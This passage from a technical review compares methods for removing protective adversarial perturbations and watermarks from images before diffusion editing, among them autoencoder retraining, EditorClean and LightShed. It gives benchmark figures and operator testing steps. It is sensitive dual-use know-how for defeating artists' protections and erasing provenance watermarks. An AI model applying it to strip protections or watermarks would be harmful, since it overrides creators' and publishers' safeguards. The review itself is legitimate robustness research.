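where $d$ is the number of entries in the latent. Training took about an hour on one RTX 3090 and needed no perturbed pictures. A separate originality loss is unnecessary because the target is already the old latent.

VAE-Trans made edits of perturbed pictures closer to clean edits, though its PSNR was lower than EditorClean's. Zhao and colleagues take the improvement to mean that the perturbations are closely tied to the encoder they were computed on. Random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose, so there is little reason to expect VAE-Trans to resist a perturbation computed against VAE-Trans itself. Much of its benefit probably comes from differing from the public encoder.

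An operator can decode the corrected latent to get a cleaned picture, or put the new encoder straight into the editor. The second option is better when the operator controls the editor, because it avoids an extra pass through the autoencoder.

### CAT: fitting the autoencoder to the perturbed pictures

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, adapt the autoencoder to the perturbed pictures that someone is about to use for fine-tuning. They add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices attached to the frozen layers, and train them for 1,000 steps to minimise

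$$\lVert \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{adv}}))-x_{\text{adv}}\rVert_2^2$$

As with UDAP, the target has to be the perturbed picture. This works because a perturbed picture looks almost right to a person, so an autoencoder that reproduces it faithfully has a latent that is almost right too. The method uses no prompt or style label, but a service would need a new adapter for each customer's set of pictures, which may be practical for fine-tuning but not for single edits.

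Peng and colleagues tested adapters on the encoder, the decoder or both, using DreamBooth and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their face similarity score multiplies the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds a face by how closely the face matches the real person. These are the scores for CelebA-HQ faces (higher is better):

| Perturbation | No adapter | Both | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
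| AdvDM | 0.340 | 0.643 | 0.529 | 0.344 |
| Mist | 0.160 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.152 |
| Glaze | 0.363 | 0.610 | 0.577 | 0.398 |
| MetaCloak | 0.497 | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.507 |

Adapting only the decoder hardly changed similarity, which suggests that most of the problem is in the encoder. It did raise a separate face-quality score for all nine perturbations tested on CelebA-HQ, though by less than an encoder adapter did. The study covered only five people per dataset. The results also include no scores for models trained on clean photographs, so they don't show how complete the recovery was.

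Another experiment points to the encoder. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on a single picture until it reproduced that picture. The model learned the latents of perturbed pictures about as accurately as the latent of the clean one. The denoiser apparently learns the latents it receives, but the encoder produces the wrong latents for perturbed pictures.

Hardening only the encoder's mean may not be enough. *VOID* (2026) measured how sensitive the outputs of five encoders are to changes in the picture. For Stable Diffusion 1, the sensitivity was 0.67 for the mean and 5.59 for the variance output. In the other four encoders, the variance output was 4.5 to 14.6 times as sensitive as the mean. SRL-VAE's originality loss covers the variance, but only for clean pictures. An operator can avoid this weakness by passing the mean to the denoiser instead of drawing a random latent, because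 the variance then has no effect.

### What "decoder stability" can mean

SRL-VAE and VAE-Trans leave the decoder unchanged, so it still acts on any error that remains in the latent. People call a decoder stable for several reasons:

- **Low sensitivity:** a small error in the latent causes only a small error in the picture.
- **Low drift:** a picture survives repeated encoding and decoding.
- **Repeatability:** processing the same upload twice gives the same result.

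A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a decoder multiplies every latent by 8 and its encoder divides every picture by 8. The round trip is perfect, so nothing drifts, but the decoder makes any error in the latent eight times larger.

The decoders in these models always turn the same latent into the same picture, so repeatability depends mostly on other parts of the system. Results vary because a sanitiser adds random noise, the encoder draws a random latent, or the editor starts from a different seed.

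### How a latent error becomes a pixel error

For a small latent error $\delta_z$, the change in the picture is approximately

$$\mathcal{D}(z+\delta_z)-\mathcal{D}(z)\approx J\,\delta_z$$

where $J$, the decoder's Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each pixel value changes with each latent entry. Some directions in the latent have a high gain, meaning that a small step along them changes the picture a lot, and others have a low gain.

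Retraining an encoder can reduce the latent error but increase the pixel error. For example, a decoder might have only two directions, with gains of 0.5 and 8. An error of 0.1 along the first changes the picture by 0.05, while the same error along the second changes it by 0.8. If the encoder leaves an error of 0.5 along the low-gain direction and 0.05 along the high-gain one, the latent error is about 0.50 and the pixel error is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.47$. If retraining reduces the first error to 0.1 but increases the second to 0.1, the latent error falls by 72%, to 0.14, but the pixel error rises by 70%, to 0.80.

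VAE-Trans could make this kind of mistake, because its loss counts errors in all latent directions equally. SRL-VAE's main loss compares decoded pictures, so it penalises errors along high-gain directions most. But an error along a low-gain direction barely changes the reconstruction, and the denoiser still receives it and may respond badly. The originality loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to clean pictures. Adding VAE-Trans's latent loss to SRL-VAE's training would penalise both kinds of error, though neither group tried it.

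When errors vary from picture to picture, their average effect depends on how they are spread across the directions. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, give the formula

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathcal{D}(z+\delta_z)-\mathcal{D}(z)\rVert_2^2\approx\operatorname{tr}\big(J^\top J\,C\big), \qquad C=\mathbb{E}[\delta_z\delta_z^\top]$$

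In the two-direction example, if random errors had the same average size along both directions, the high-gain direction would account for more than 99% of the squared pixel error. An operator can therefore reduce damage by making the decoder less sensitive, or by shrinking the encoder's remaining errors along the directions where the decoder is most sensitive.

The formula is accurate only for small errors. *Information Is Not Implementation* (2026) measured the gain of several decoders along different groups of latent directions. For one decoder trained without noise, the gain of the last group was 51 times that of the first with a small step, but 27 times with a step four times as large. A perturbation can move the latent far, so a test should include errors of realistic size.

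### Sensitive decoders and training on noisy latents

Some newer image generators replace the usual encoder with a vision model built to recognise what pictures show. These systems, called representation autoencoders, have much larger latents. In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one whose latent has 768 channels. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, this latent contains 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture itself, while Stable Diffusion's contains 4,096.

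Liu and colleagues found that slight noise in these latents produced obvious artefacts. They fine-tuned the decoder on noisy latents and compared the PSNR of reconstructed COCO photographs:

| Decoder | Clean latent | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.32 dB | 17.72 dB | 13.68 dB |
| Fine-tuned with noise of exactly 0.1 | 25.45 dB | 23.56 dB | 19.98 dB |
| Fine-tuned with noise from 0 to 0.2 | 30.91 dB | 23.78 dB | 21.61 dB |

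With the original decoder, noise of 0.1 raised the typical pixel error from about 6 grey levels to 33. Fine-tuning the decoder with varied noise halved the error to about 16 and reduced quality on clean latents by only 1.4 dB. Fine-tuning with fixed noise reduced it by nearly 7 dB, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the decoder learning to ignore fine detail in the latent. VAE-Trans's encoder was trained at a single noise level and without clean inputs, so it may lose detail in a similar way.

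They explain the sensitivity by the number of directions in a large latent. Real pictures occupy only a few of them, and training gives the decoder no reason to behave well along the rest. In a toy experiment, they placed two-dimensional points in a larger space, trained a diffusion model on them, and decoded its samples with

$$\mathcal{D}(z)=P^\top z+\alpha\,\sin(U^\top z)\,W$$

where $P$ spans the real data, $U$ spans all the other directions, $W$ is a random matrix, and $\alpha$ now sets the decoder's response to those other directions. With $\alpha=0$ the size of the space hardly mattered. With a larger $\alpha$, samples strayed further from the data as the space grew, up to 128 dimensions.

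Liu and colleagues conclude that small errors accumulate across the extra directions. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it scales $W$ down as the dimension grows. An error of fixed size in every extra direction would therefore have about the same total effect in 20 dimensions as in 128. The worse results probably mean that the diffusion model made larger errors in the larger space. The measurements on the real decoder don't depend on this explanation.

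Other work supports training on noisy latents. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) found that this training improved generated images with every encoder tested, in one case lowering FID from 16.14 to 8.38, although reconstruction FID became slightly worse.

The type of noise used in training matters too. Du and colleagues averaged the outputs of 23 layers of a vision model to form a latent. Leaving out one shallow layer reduced their original decoder's reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB. After they retrained the decoder on averages of random subsets of layers, the drop was less than 0.5 dB. Decoding the same generated latents with the new decoder also improved FID from 3.01 to 2.21. Training with Gaussian noise of equal strength didn't make the decoder as tolerant. This suggests training a sanitiser's decoder on the latent errors found in cleaned pictures.

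Retraining the decoder is fairly safe for the rest of the model because the denoiser never receives the decoder's output. But Peng and colleagues' results suggest that it can't replace repairing the encoder. Doing both might work well, with a hardened encoder removing most of the error and a less sensitive decoder limiting the effect of the rest. However, these results come from representation autoencoders, and Stable Diffusion's decoder may be much less sensitive because its latent is much smaller.

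### What the theory of robust autoencoders guarantees

An encoder with a larger variance spreads each picture over a wider region of latents, so a small shift caused by a perturbation matters less. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, made this precise. They call an autoencoder $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the usual one. To a first approximation, this holds for every perturbation shorter than a margin $R$, where

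$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\min_i\sigma_i(x)\big)\,\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\lVert J_{\mathcal{E}}(x)\rVert_F}$$

Here $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures its overall size, and $p_r$ is the probability that an unperturbed picture's reconstruction falls within $r$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts $p_r$ to a number of standard deviations. With a smallest $\sigma$ of 0.1, a $p_r$ of 84% and a Jacobian of size 2, the guaranteed margin is about 0.05.

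Doubling $\sigma$ would double the margin if $p_r$ stayed the same. But more variance makes ordinary reconstructions less accurate, and once $p_r$ falls below 50% the guarantee disappears. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was built mainly to reconstruct images faithfully, so its variance probably provides little protection.

Camuto and colleagues assumed that perturbations affect only the mean. This assumption was reasonable for their small networks, where attacks on the mean caused most of the damage, but *VOID*'s measurements suggest it may not hold for current encoders that draw random latents.

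Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, also showed that random variation in the latent during training penalises decoders whose output changes sharply between neighbouring latents. This acts as a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, which measures how much it can stretch distances. Adding noise to the input pictures has a similar effect on the encoder. Liu and colleagues' noisy latents and VAE-Trans's noisy pictures plausibly help for these reasons.

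Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, impose hard limits instead. They constrain every layer so that the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a$ and the encoder's mean one of at most $b$. If the encoder's standard deviations are fixed at $\sigma$, the reconstruction stays within $r$ with a probability above $\epsilon$ for every perturbation shorter than

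$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2-4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2}$$

With $a=b=10$, $r=8$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2=0.1$, the margin is about 0.05. Halving both Lipschitz constants raises it to 0.22. In this formula, variance can only reduce the margin, because random variation uses up part of the allowed distance. In Barrett and colleagues' measurements, the Lipschitz constants mattered much more than the variance.

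Even the larger margin guarantees very little. These values come from experiments on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A perturbation of length 0.22, spread evenly over such an image, changes each pixel by about 2 grey levels, and a distance of 8 allows an average error of about 73 grey levels. The measured margins were larger than the guaranteed margins. However, constants below about five damaged reconstruction too much, and constants above ten made the network about as vulnerable as an ordinary one.

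The networks had only three layers and usually ten latent dimensions. A perturbation that changes every value of a 512 by 512 colour photograph by 16/255 has a length of about 56, hundreds of times the larger margin. The theory helps explain which kinds of training should make an autoencoder more robust, but it offers no useful guarantee for a model like Stable Diffusion.

### Drift over repeated encoding and decoding

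Every method that returns a cleaned picture through an autoencoder encodes and decodes it once before the editor does so again. One extra round may do little visible harm, but the losses build up if customers edit a picture many times. *REED-VAE* (2025) found significant artefacts after 5 to 10 rounds of encoding and decoding, without any editing. Fine detail disappeared and false detail accumulated.

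Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, put 179 pictures through 25 rounds of encoding and decoding, saving each result with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder lost 12.48 dB between rounds 5 and 25. The researchers then modified the encoder and decoder, without training, so that encoding exactly undoes decoding, and the loss fell to 0.57 dB. The first round can still change a picture, but later rounds would change nothing if pixel values weren't rounded. The modification doesn't make the encoder resist perturbations, however, because a perturbed picture can still receive the wrong latent in the first round.

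Zhao and colleagues found that IMPRESS made pictures worse than leaving them uncleaned. Its objective favours pictures without the fine detail that the autoencoder loses, which could cause blurring without any drift. Zhao and colleagues instead blamed excessive noise from diffusion and errors accumulating over repeated encoding and decoding, inferring both causes from the quality of the output. Neither cause fits the method as Cao and colleagues describe it. IMPRESS has no diffusion step, and although it runs the autoencoder many times, it never passes one reconstruction on as the next input.

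### Testing a decoder before relying on it

None of the studies of SRL-VAE, VAE-Trans or CAT measures the decoder's sensitivity directly. Lee and colleagues' tests with random directions examine the encoder, and their reconstruction scores combine both halves of the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues measured distances between latents, and they used a decoder-only adapter to test whether changing the decoder helps, not how much the decoder magnifies errors. IMPRESS and UDAP rely on the error of a whole round trip, which also combines the effects of the encoder and decoder. The direct measurements come from research on image generation, which didn't test adversarial perturbations.

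An operator can combine the two kinds of test, using clean pictures typical of the service along with perturbed and cleaned copies of them:

1. **Add random noise to clean latents.** *RAC* (2026) provides a simple procedure. It adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the latent's own standard deviation, decodes the clean and noisy latents, and measures the mean squared difference between the two pictures. The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and reported 95% confidence intervals. It showed that a decoder working in several steps changed its output 45% to 80% less than a small single-step one.

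2. **Use the errors that cleaning leaves behind.** Subtract the clean picture's latent from the cleaned picture's latent, or, with a retrained encoder, subtract the original encoder's latent for the clean picture from the new encoder's latent for the perturbed one. Add this error to the clean latent and decode. Then repeat with random noise of the same length. If the real error changes the picture much more than the noise does, it lies along directions to which the decoder is sensitive, and the random-noise test alone would have been too optimistic.

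3. **Repeat the round trip.** Encode and decode clean pictures 25 times, saving 8-bit files in between as Libman and colleagues did, and compare rounds 1, 5, 15 and 25 with the original. Test the retrained encoder together with the frozen decoder, since that is the pair customers would use.

4. **Change the random seeds.** Clean each upload ten times with different seeds, edit every result with the same prompt and editor seed, and compare the edits with one another. Zhao and colleagues fixed the editor's seed to reduce random variation. That makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it hides how much a customer's results would vary, so the operator should also clean a picture once and edit it with several seeds.

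5. **Recompute the perturbations.** Run the second test again with perturbations computed against the retrained encoder. If the latent errors become much larger, the encoder had mostly been benefiting from its difference from the public one, and that benefit would end if its weights leaked.

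## What is lost by ignoring the prompt and the perturbation's origin

A sanitiser that works from pixels alone has to estimate which details belong to the picture. Giving it a written instruction, a description of the picture, or examples of the perturbation might improve the cleaning, but the sanitiser would then depend on something that may be wrong or unavailable. EditorClean uses the smallest such addition, a single sentence that stays the same for every picture.

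### One sentence for every picture

EditorClean treats cleaning as an edit and uses FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model with 12 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues put the uploaded image in the left of two side-by-side panels, and the model generates the right panel. The accompanying sentence describes two images of the same scene, with the right one "exactly the same as on the left but with the noise removed".

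The layout comes from ICEdit, an earlier editing method. It suits an inpainting model, which has already learned to make new regions consistent with their surroundings. For training, the left panel holds a clean picture $x$ with Gaussian noise $n$ added, and the right panel holds $x$ itself:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathcal{G}_\theta(x+n,\,y)-x\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_\theta$ is the model and $y$ is the fixed sentence. Zhao and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which add about 0.1% to the number of parameters. Training took about four hours on one RTX 3090. To clean an upload, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then run the model, which takes about a minute per picture.

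DiffPure denoises a noisy copy of the upload, while EditorClean draws a new picture using the upload as a reference. This gives EditorClean more freedom to leave the perturbation out, but also to change the scene. In one test, a standard classifier recognised 78.5% of 1,024 untouched ImageNet photographs. It recognised 69.0% of the same photographs after EditorClean and 64.4% after DiffPure. The classifier may be reacting to changes that a person would overlook, but EditorClean's loss of nearly ten points suggests that redrawing often alters more than noise.

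### Whether a different architecture helps

Zhao and colleagues credit much of EditorClean's success to its architecture. Most protective perturbations target Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions. FLUX uses a transformer, which splits the latent into patches and relates every patch to every other. Because the two networks compute their outputs so differently, a perturbation tuned to one network's gradients may have little effect on the other.

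However, transformers aren't inherently resistant. Xue and Chen spoiled the edits of DiT-XL, also a transformer, by computing perturbations against it. Resistance seems to depend on the sanitiser differing from the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues' test supports this, because EditorClean removed much of the effect of perturbations computed on Step1X-Edit, even though both models are transformers.

The same test casts doubt on architecture as the reason EditorClean outperforms GrIDPure. GrIDPure uses a U-Net that works on pixels, so it differs more from Step1X-Edit than EditorClean does. If a difference in architecture were decisive, GrIDPure should have had the advantage. Instead, edits after GrIDPure scored 20.2 to 20.6 dB, more than 2 dB below those after EditorClean. EditorClean's larger model and its training on pairs of noisy and clean images are at least as likely to explain the gap.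 Separating these causes would require training a U-Net of similar size to EditorClean on the same pairs.

### Does a fixed sentence count as information?

EditorClean still counts as content-agnostic because its fixed sentence carries no information about any particular picture. The model could be trained to do the same thing without any text. Zhao and colleagues drop the text from a tenth of the training examples, but they don't report how well the model cleans without it.

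A fixed sentence can still suit some pictures better than others. A request to remove noise is harmless for a smooth studio portrait, but the model may treat film grain or the dots of a stippled drawing as noise. An operator should test the sentence on such pictures before applying it to every upload.

A sanitiser also relies on the perturbation's origin if an operator picks the best sentence or noise level for each type of perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tried four noise levels on six types of perturbation and found that the types causing the most visible distortion needed more noise. Using 0.1 for all six, instead of the best level for each, lowered the PSNR of edits by at most 0.8 dB, and by less than 0.4 dB for four of them. Ignoring the perturbation's origin therefore loses little here, at least among perturbations with the same budget.

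### Ordinary image editors as sanitisers

In the main experiments of *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave unmodified image-to-image models a perturbed picture and a generic request such as "Denoise the image". Four of the models were open diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX. These add noise to the picture's latent and then denoise it. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls the amount of noise. The fifth model was OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which they used on smaller sets of pictures because of its price.

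Their eight case studies include several kinds of hidden signal:

- UnGANable perturbs a photograph of a face so that a GAN, an older type of image generator, can't reconstruct the person accurately.
- PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring are invisible watermarks, each the subject of one case study.
- SIREN adds a mark that a model learns during fine-tuning, so that an owner can later show that someone trained on the pictures.
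- Mist appears in three case studies, which compare the general models with INSIGHT, noisy upscaling and LightShed.

Only two of the four studies, UnGANable and Mist, involve perturbations meant to make a model misbehave. The watermark results matter to an operator because cleaning can erase records of where a picture came from. After FLUX processed pictures with the PRC watermark, the detection rate fell from 100% to 25.8%. A service that relies on watermarks should read them before it cleans an upload.

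Pleimling and colleagues left the models unmodified but tuned the strength, which ranged from 0.025 to 0.45, in every case study except the comparison with INSIGHT, where they reused the value from the PRC study. For the first four case studies, they also reported the best of eight pairs of prompts. (Each pair has a request and a "negative" prompt describing what to avoid; FLUX takes only the request.) They describe their method as free of protection-specific adaptation, but a service that doesn't know which perturbation it has received would have to use one strength and one prompt throughout, so its results would probably be worse.

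They also conclude that latent models remove protections better than DiffPure, which works on pixels. Xue and Chen found latent models unreliable as sanitisers, but the two results may both hold, because Xue and Chen's perturbations targeted the encoders of latent models, while UnGANable's did not target any of the models that did the cleaning. DiffPure also ran with at least 200 noise steps on the faces, twice the heavier setting that Zhao, Duan and colleagues had used on portraits, while the latent models needed a strength of only 0.025.

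### Cleaning with and without a prompt

Pleimling and colleagues repeated four case studies with an empty prompt. Each cell below gives the result with a prompt, then without one. For UnGANable, at a budget of 0.06, the figure is the share of faces that the GAN could again reconstruct recognisably, so higher is better. For the other three, it is the rate at which a detector still found the mark, so lower is better.

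| Model | UnGANable, faces recovered | PRC, still detected | VINE, still detected | SIREN, still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.3% / 66.2% | 87.8% / 86.2% | 98.6% / 98.7% | 14.7% / 12.0% |
| SDXL | 63.7% / 74.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 72.0% / 77.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SD3 | 77.8% / 70.9% | 26.2% / 28.6% | 81.7% / 85.4% | 0.1% / 1.5% |
| FLUX | 76.1% / 76.1% | 25.8% / 42.0% | 87.8% / 95.6% | 1.6% / 47.2% |

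The prompt helped in ten of the sixteen comparisons, hurt in four and made no difference in two. Many of the differences are small. The large ones are with FLUX on PRC and SIREN, where the prompt helped, and with SDXL on UnGANable, where it hurt.

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that prompting works better in all four case studies, but choosing the best of eight prompt pairs favours the prompted method. On UnGANable, where they published SD3's results for every pair, recovery ranged from 63.7% to 77.8% and averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.9% for the empty prompt. Six of the eight pairs did worse than the empty prompt. The two that did better both asked the model to "smoothen" the picture, which may suit faces but could be a poor instruction for a heavily textured painting.

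The overall lead on UnGANable is also fragile. Pleimling and colleagues tested three perturbation budgets. With the prompt pair they selected, the best model recovered 76.4%, 77.8% and 72.5% of faces. Without a prompt, the best model recovered 76.9%, 76.1% and 72.5%. The prompted method therefore lost at the first budget, won at the middle one and tied at the last. The percentages imply a test set of 234 faces at the middle budget, so it won there by four faces.

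A prompt may also make a model change the picture more. In fifteen of the sixteen comparisons, the pictures cleaned without a prompt had higher PSNR, though often by less than half a decibel. A prompt may therefore act like a slightly higher strength setting, removing more of both the perturbation and the picture.

For FLUX on SIREN, that can't be the whole explanation. At a reduced strength of 0.25, prompted FLUX left the mark detectable in 8.9% of tests, with a PSNR of 31.7 dB. Prompt-free FLUX did worse on both measures, with the mark detectable in 47.2% of tests and a PSNR of 29.2 dB. The prompted setup clearly helped, but the prompt itself may not be the reason, because the prompt-free runs also set the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a prompt steers the model, to 1. A fairer test would tune strength and guidance separately for each method on one set of pictures, then compare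 the methods on another.

### When the cleaned picture looks better than the original

GPT Image 1 produced the most attractive results. Its cleaned versions of the UnGANable photographs scored 0.64 on a measure of face quality, while the originals scored 0.54. The higher score means that the model changed the faces, but a sanitiser is supposed to return the same picture.

The improvement in quality did little for recognition. When Pleimling and colleagues gave GPT Image 1 the faces on which SD3 had failed, it recovered two of about fifty, raising the overall recovery rate from 77.8% to 78.6%. In another case study, the model turned a watermarked picture of a white tiger with a crown into a visibly different picture of the same subject. A customer might accept that for a stock illustration, but probably not for a photograph of a relative.

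Ordinary user ratings can hide this problem. In one study, Pleimling and colleagues trained textual inversion on small groups of cat photographs and asked people to compare the generated cats. For most pairs, the raters judged cats generated from GPT-cleaned photographs more appropriate than those generated from clean ones. They were asked about noise, detail, realism and fit to the word "cat", but not about resemblance to the cats in the photographs. Operators of editing services should measure identity and small details directly, for example by comparing faces, lettering and logos before and after cleaning.

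Using a commercial service to clean images also means accepting its safety filters. GPT Image 1 rejected nine of 100 watermarked images as unsafe, although Pleimling and colleagues judged all 100 safe.

### A description of the picture

A description could help most when heavy noise has hidden detail. If a blurred shape might be a rope or a snake, for example, a correct caption identifies it. With light noise, the pixels are usually clear enough to identify the shape, so a caption helps less.

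Hönig and colleagues used automatic captions when they ran DiffPure with SDXL, but there is little direct evidence on how much captions improve cleaning, and their risks are easier to predict. A wrong caption could lead the sanitiser to draw the wrong object, and the perturbation itself might cause the captioning error. MIRAGE, for instance, changes how vision models interpret a picture without changing how it looks to a person. Even a correct caption such as "an elderly woman in a garden" might make the sanitiser draw a more typical elderly woman than the one pictured. An operator trying captions should compare them with an empty prompt at the same noise level and include some deliberately wrong ones.

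The user's prompt is less suitable as a description of the picture, because it usually describes what the picture should become. If a customer types "give her a red coat", a sanitiser that follows the prompt may begin the edit itself. The cleaned copy would then be useless for the customer's next request. A sanitiser that ignores the prompt can clean a picture once for any number of edits.

INSIGHT uses a camera photograph of the perturbed image as a reference. It adjusts the image until a diffusion model's encoder and denoiser respond to it much as they do to the photograph. The photograph shows roughly what a person sees, and taking it presumably disrupts the fine pattern of the perturbation.

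Pleimling and colleagues compared INSIGHT with FLUX on 19 Van Gogh paintings perturbed with Mist. They trained DreamBooth on the uncleaned paintings and on each cleaned set. A classifier placed Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated pictures without cleaning, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX. INSIGHT's extra photograph didn't make up for FLUX's stronger model. Both methods changed the paintings a lot, lowering their PSNR relative to the originals from 25.9 dB before cleaning to 17.9 dB after INSIGHT and 19.6 dB after FLUX. INSIGHT is also impractical for a service that receives thousands of uploads.

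### Examples of the perturbation

When a protection tool is public, anyone can run it on clean pictures and collect matching pairs. *LightShed* uses such examples to learn what a tool's perturbations look like. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. An autoencoder learns to suppress the picture's content and output only an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. LightShed then computes the entropy of this estimate:

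$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of entries in the estimate that have the value $i$. For a clean picture the estimate should be nearly blank, with an entropy close to zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x_{\text{adv}}-\hat\delta$$

LightShed is content-agnostic, but it depends on the perturbation's origin. In return, unlike the general sanitisers, it can leave unflagged pictures untouched, so most clean uploads aren't damaged. If its estimate of the perturbation is exact, subtracting it also restores the original completely, including film grain and brushwork that DiffPure and EditorClean have to reconstruct.

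LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If a test of 1,000 clean pictures produced no false alarms, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongly altered pictures per million clean uploads.

Subtraction is riskier than detection because a bad estimate adds a second perturbation to the first. Suppose the estimate has the same length as the true perturbation and a correlation of $\rho$ with it. The squared error that remains is

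$$\lVert\delta-\hat\delta\rVert_2^2=2(1-\rho)\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, subtraction removes 80% of the squared error. At 0.5 it removes none, and at 0 it doubles the error. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade perturbations are closely tied to the content of each picture, so LightShed has to predict a new pattern every time instead of memorising one and subtracting it everywhere. They also found that applying both tools to the same picture made the perturbation easier to detect.

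### Schemes that the cleaner has not learned

LightShed's developers report that a single model can recognise perturbations from several schemes. But their project page describes the detection step as finding "known poisoning techniques", and the Nightshade figures are for a scheme they could generate examples of. Those figures don't show how often LightShed would detect a scheme it had not been trained on.

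LightShed can fail even on a perturbation scheme included in its training. Pleimling and colleagues used a LightShed model whose training had included Mist to clean Mist-perturbed cat photographs. Judged by the ratings in their user study, LightShed did more harm than the perturbation. Raters found that cats generated from uncleaned Mist photographs were noisier than those generated from unperturbed photographs, but saw no significant difference on the other five questions. When the Mist photographs were first cleaned with LightShed, raters preferred the cats generated from unperturbed photographs in at least 85% of pairs on every question.

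Pleimling and colleagues take this as evidence of the limits of learning from examples. However, their test put LightShed at a disadvantage. They reduced its output from 512 by 512 pixels to 256 by 256 and skipped the detection step, treating every picture as perturbed. They also used only about 20 pairs for each cleaning method. The result shows how sensitive a specialised cleaner can be to a change in its working conditions, but is weaker evidence of how well it performs when used as designed.

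Protection tools also change. After noisy upscaling and DiffPure were used against Glaze, its team released version 2.1, which it described as more resistant to both. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a cleaner on that version's output. A service that relies on such cleaners would have to collect new examples and retrain after each important update, and it couldn't do this for a private tool.

Training on examples doesn't guarantee better cleaning either. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned a version of SDXL on 5,000 pairs of clean and UnGANable-perturbed faces. It recovered 69.7% of faces, compared with 63.7% for ordinary SDXL with a prompt and 74.8% for ordinary SDXL without one. Fine-tuning also reduced the PSNR of the cleaned pictures to 25.3 dB, compared with 32.1 dB for the prompt-free model. The comparison isn't exact because the fine-tuned model started from a different version of SDXL.

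Examples may be most useful for learning when to clean. An operator could first run a detector like LightShed's, then send flagged pictures to a general sanitiser instead of subtracting the estimated perturbation. A poor estimate would then matter only if it led to a wrong decision about whether to clean, and most unperturbed uploads would be left unchanged. This approach fails when the detector misses a new perturbation. To measure how often that happens, the operator could train the detector on all schemes but one, test it on the omitted scheme, and repeat this for each scheme.

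## Measuring what cleaning costs in output quality

An operator deciding whether to clean every upload or only flagged ones needs to know, among other things, how much harm the sanitiser does by itself. An edit of a cleaned picture can go wrong because the sanitiser damaged the picture (clean-image damage) or because some of the perturbation's effect survived (the residual effect). Stronger cleaning usually reduces the residual effect but increases clean-image damage, so the operator also needs to know which of the two is causing bad edits.

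To separate them, the operator puts a clean picture $x$ and its perturbed copy $x_{\text{adv}}$ through the same sanitiser $S$, then edits both with the same prompt and random seed. If $d$ is a measure of distance between two pictures, then

$$\text{clean-image cost} = d\big(\text{Edit}(S(x)),\ \text{Edit}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{residual effect} = d\big(\text{Edit}(S(x_{\text{adv}})),\ \text{Edit}(x)\big) - \text{clean-image cost}$$

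Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark to test EditorClean, and it provides both figures for five sanitisers. Its test set comes from *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) and has 42 pictures: 32 celebrity portraits, five objects and five animals. Each picture has five masks and ten prompts, which makes 2,100 inpainting tasks. The mask marks the part to keep, such as a face, and the editor redraws the rest.

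Zhao and colleagues computed six kinds of perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 16/255: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, AdvPaint, SDS and DiffusionGuard. SDS approximates the denoiser's gradient to save computation, and DiffusionGuard disrupts the first denoising step.

### AdvPaint on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The PSNR columns below compare each edit with the edit of the untouched original. That reference edit has no error when compared with itself, so its PSNR is infinite, and a drop in decibels can't measure how much cleaning a clean image degrades its edit. The last two columns convert the scores to typical mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

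| Sanitiser | PSNR, clean input | PSNR, AdvPaint input | Clean-image cost | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no error | 13.83 dB | 0 | 41.4 |
| JPEG | 22.23 dB | 16.94 dB | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| IMPRESS | 20.79 dB | 13.74 dB | 8.3 | 33.9 |
| GrIDPure | 16.61 dB | 16.47 dB | 21.8 | 0.7 |
| VAE-Trans | 17.55 dB | 17.30 dB | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| EditorClean | 19.58 dB | 19.35 dB | 11.0 | 0.6 |

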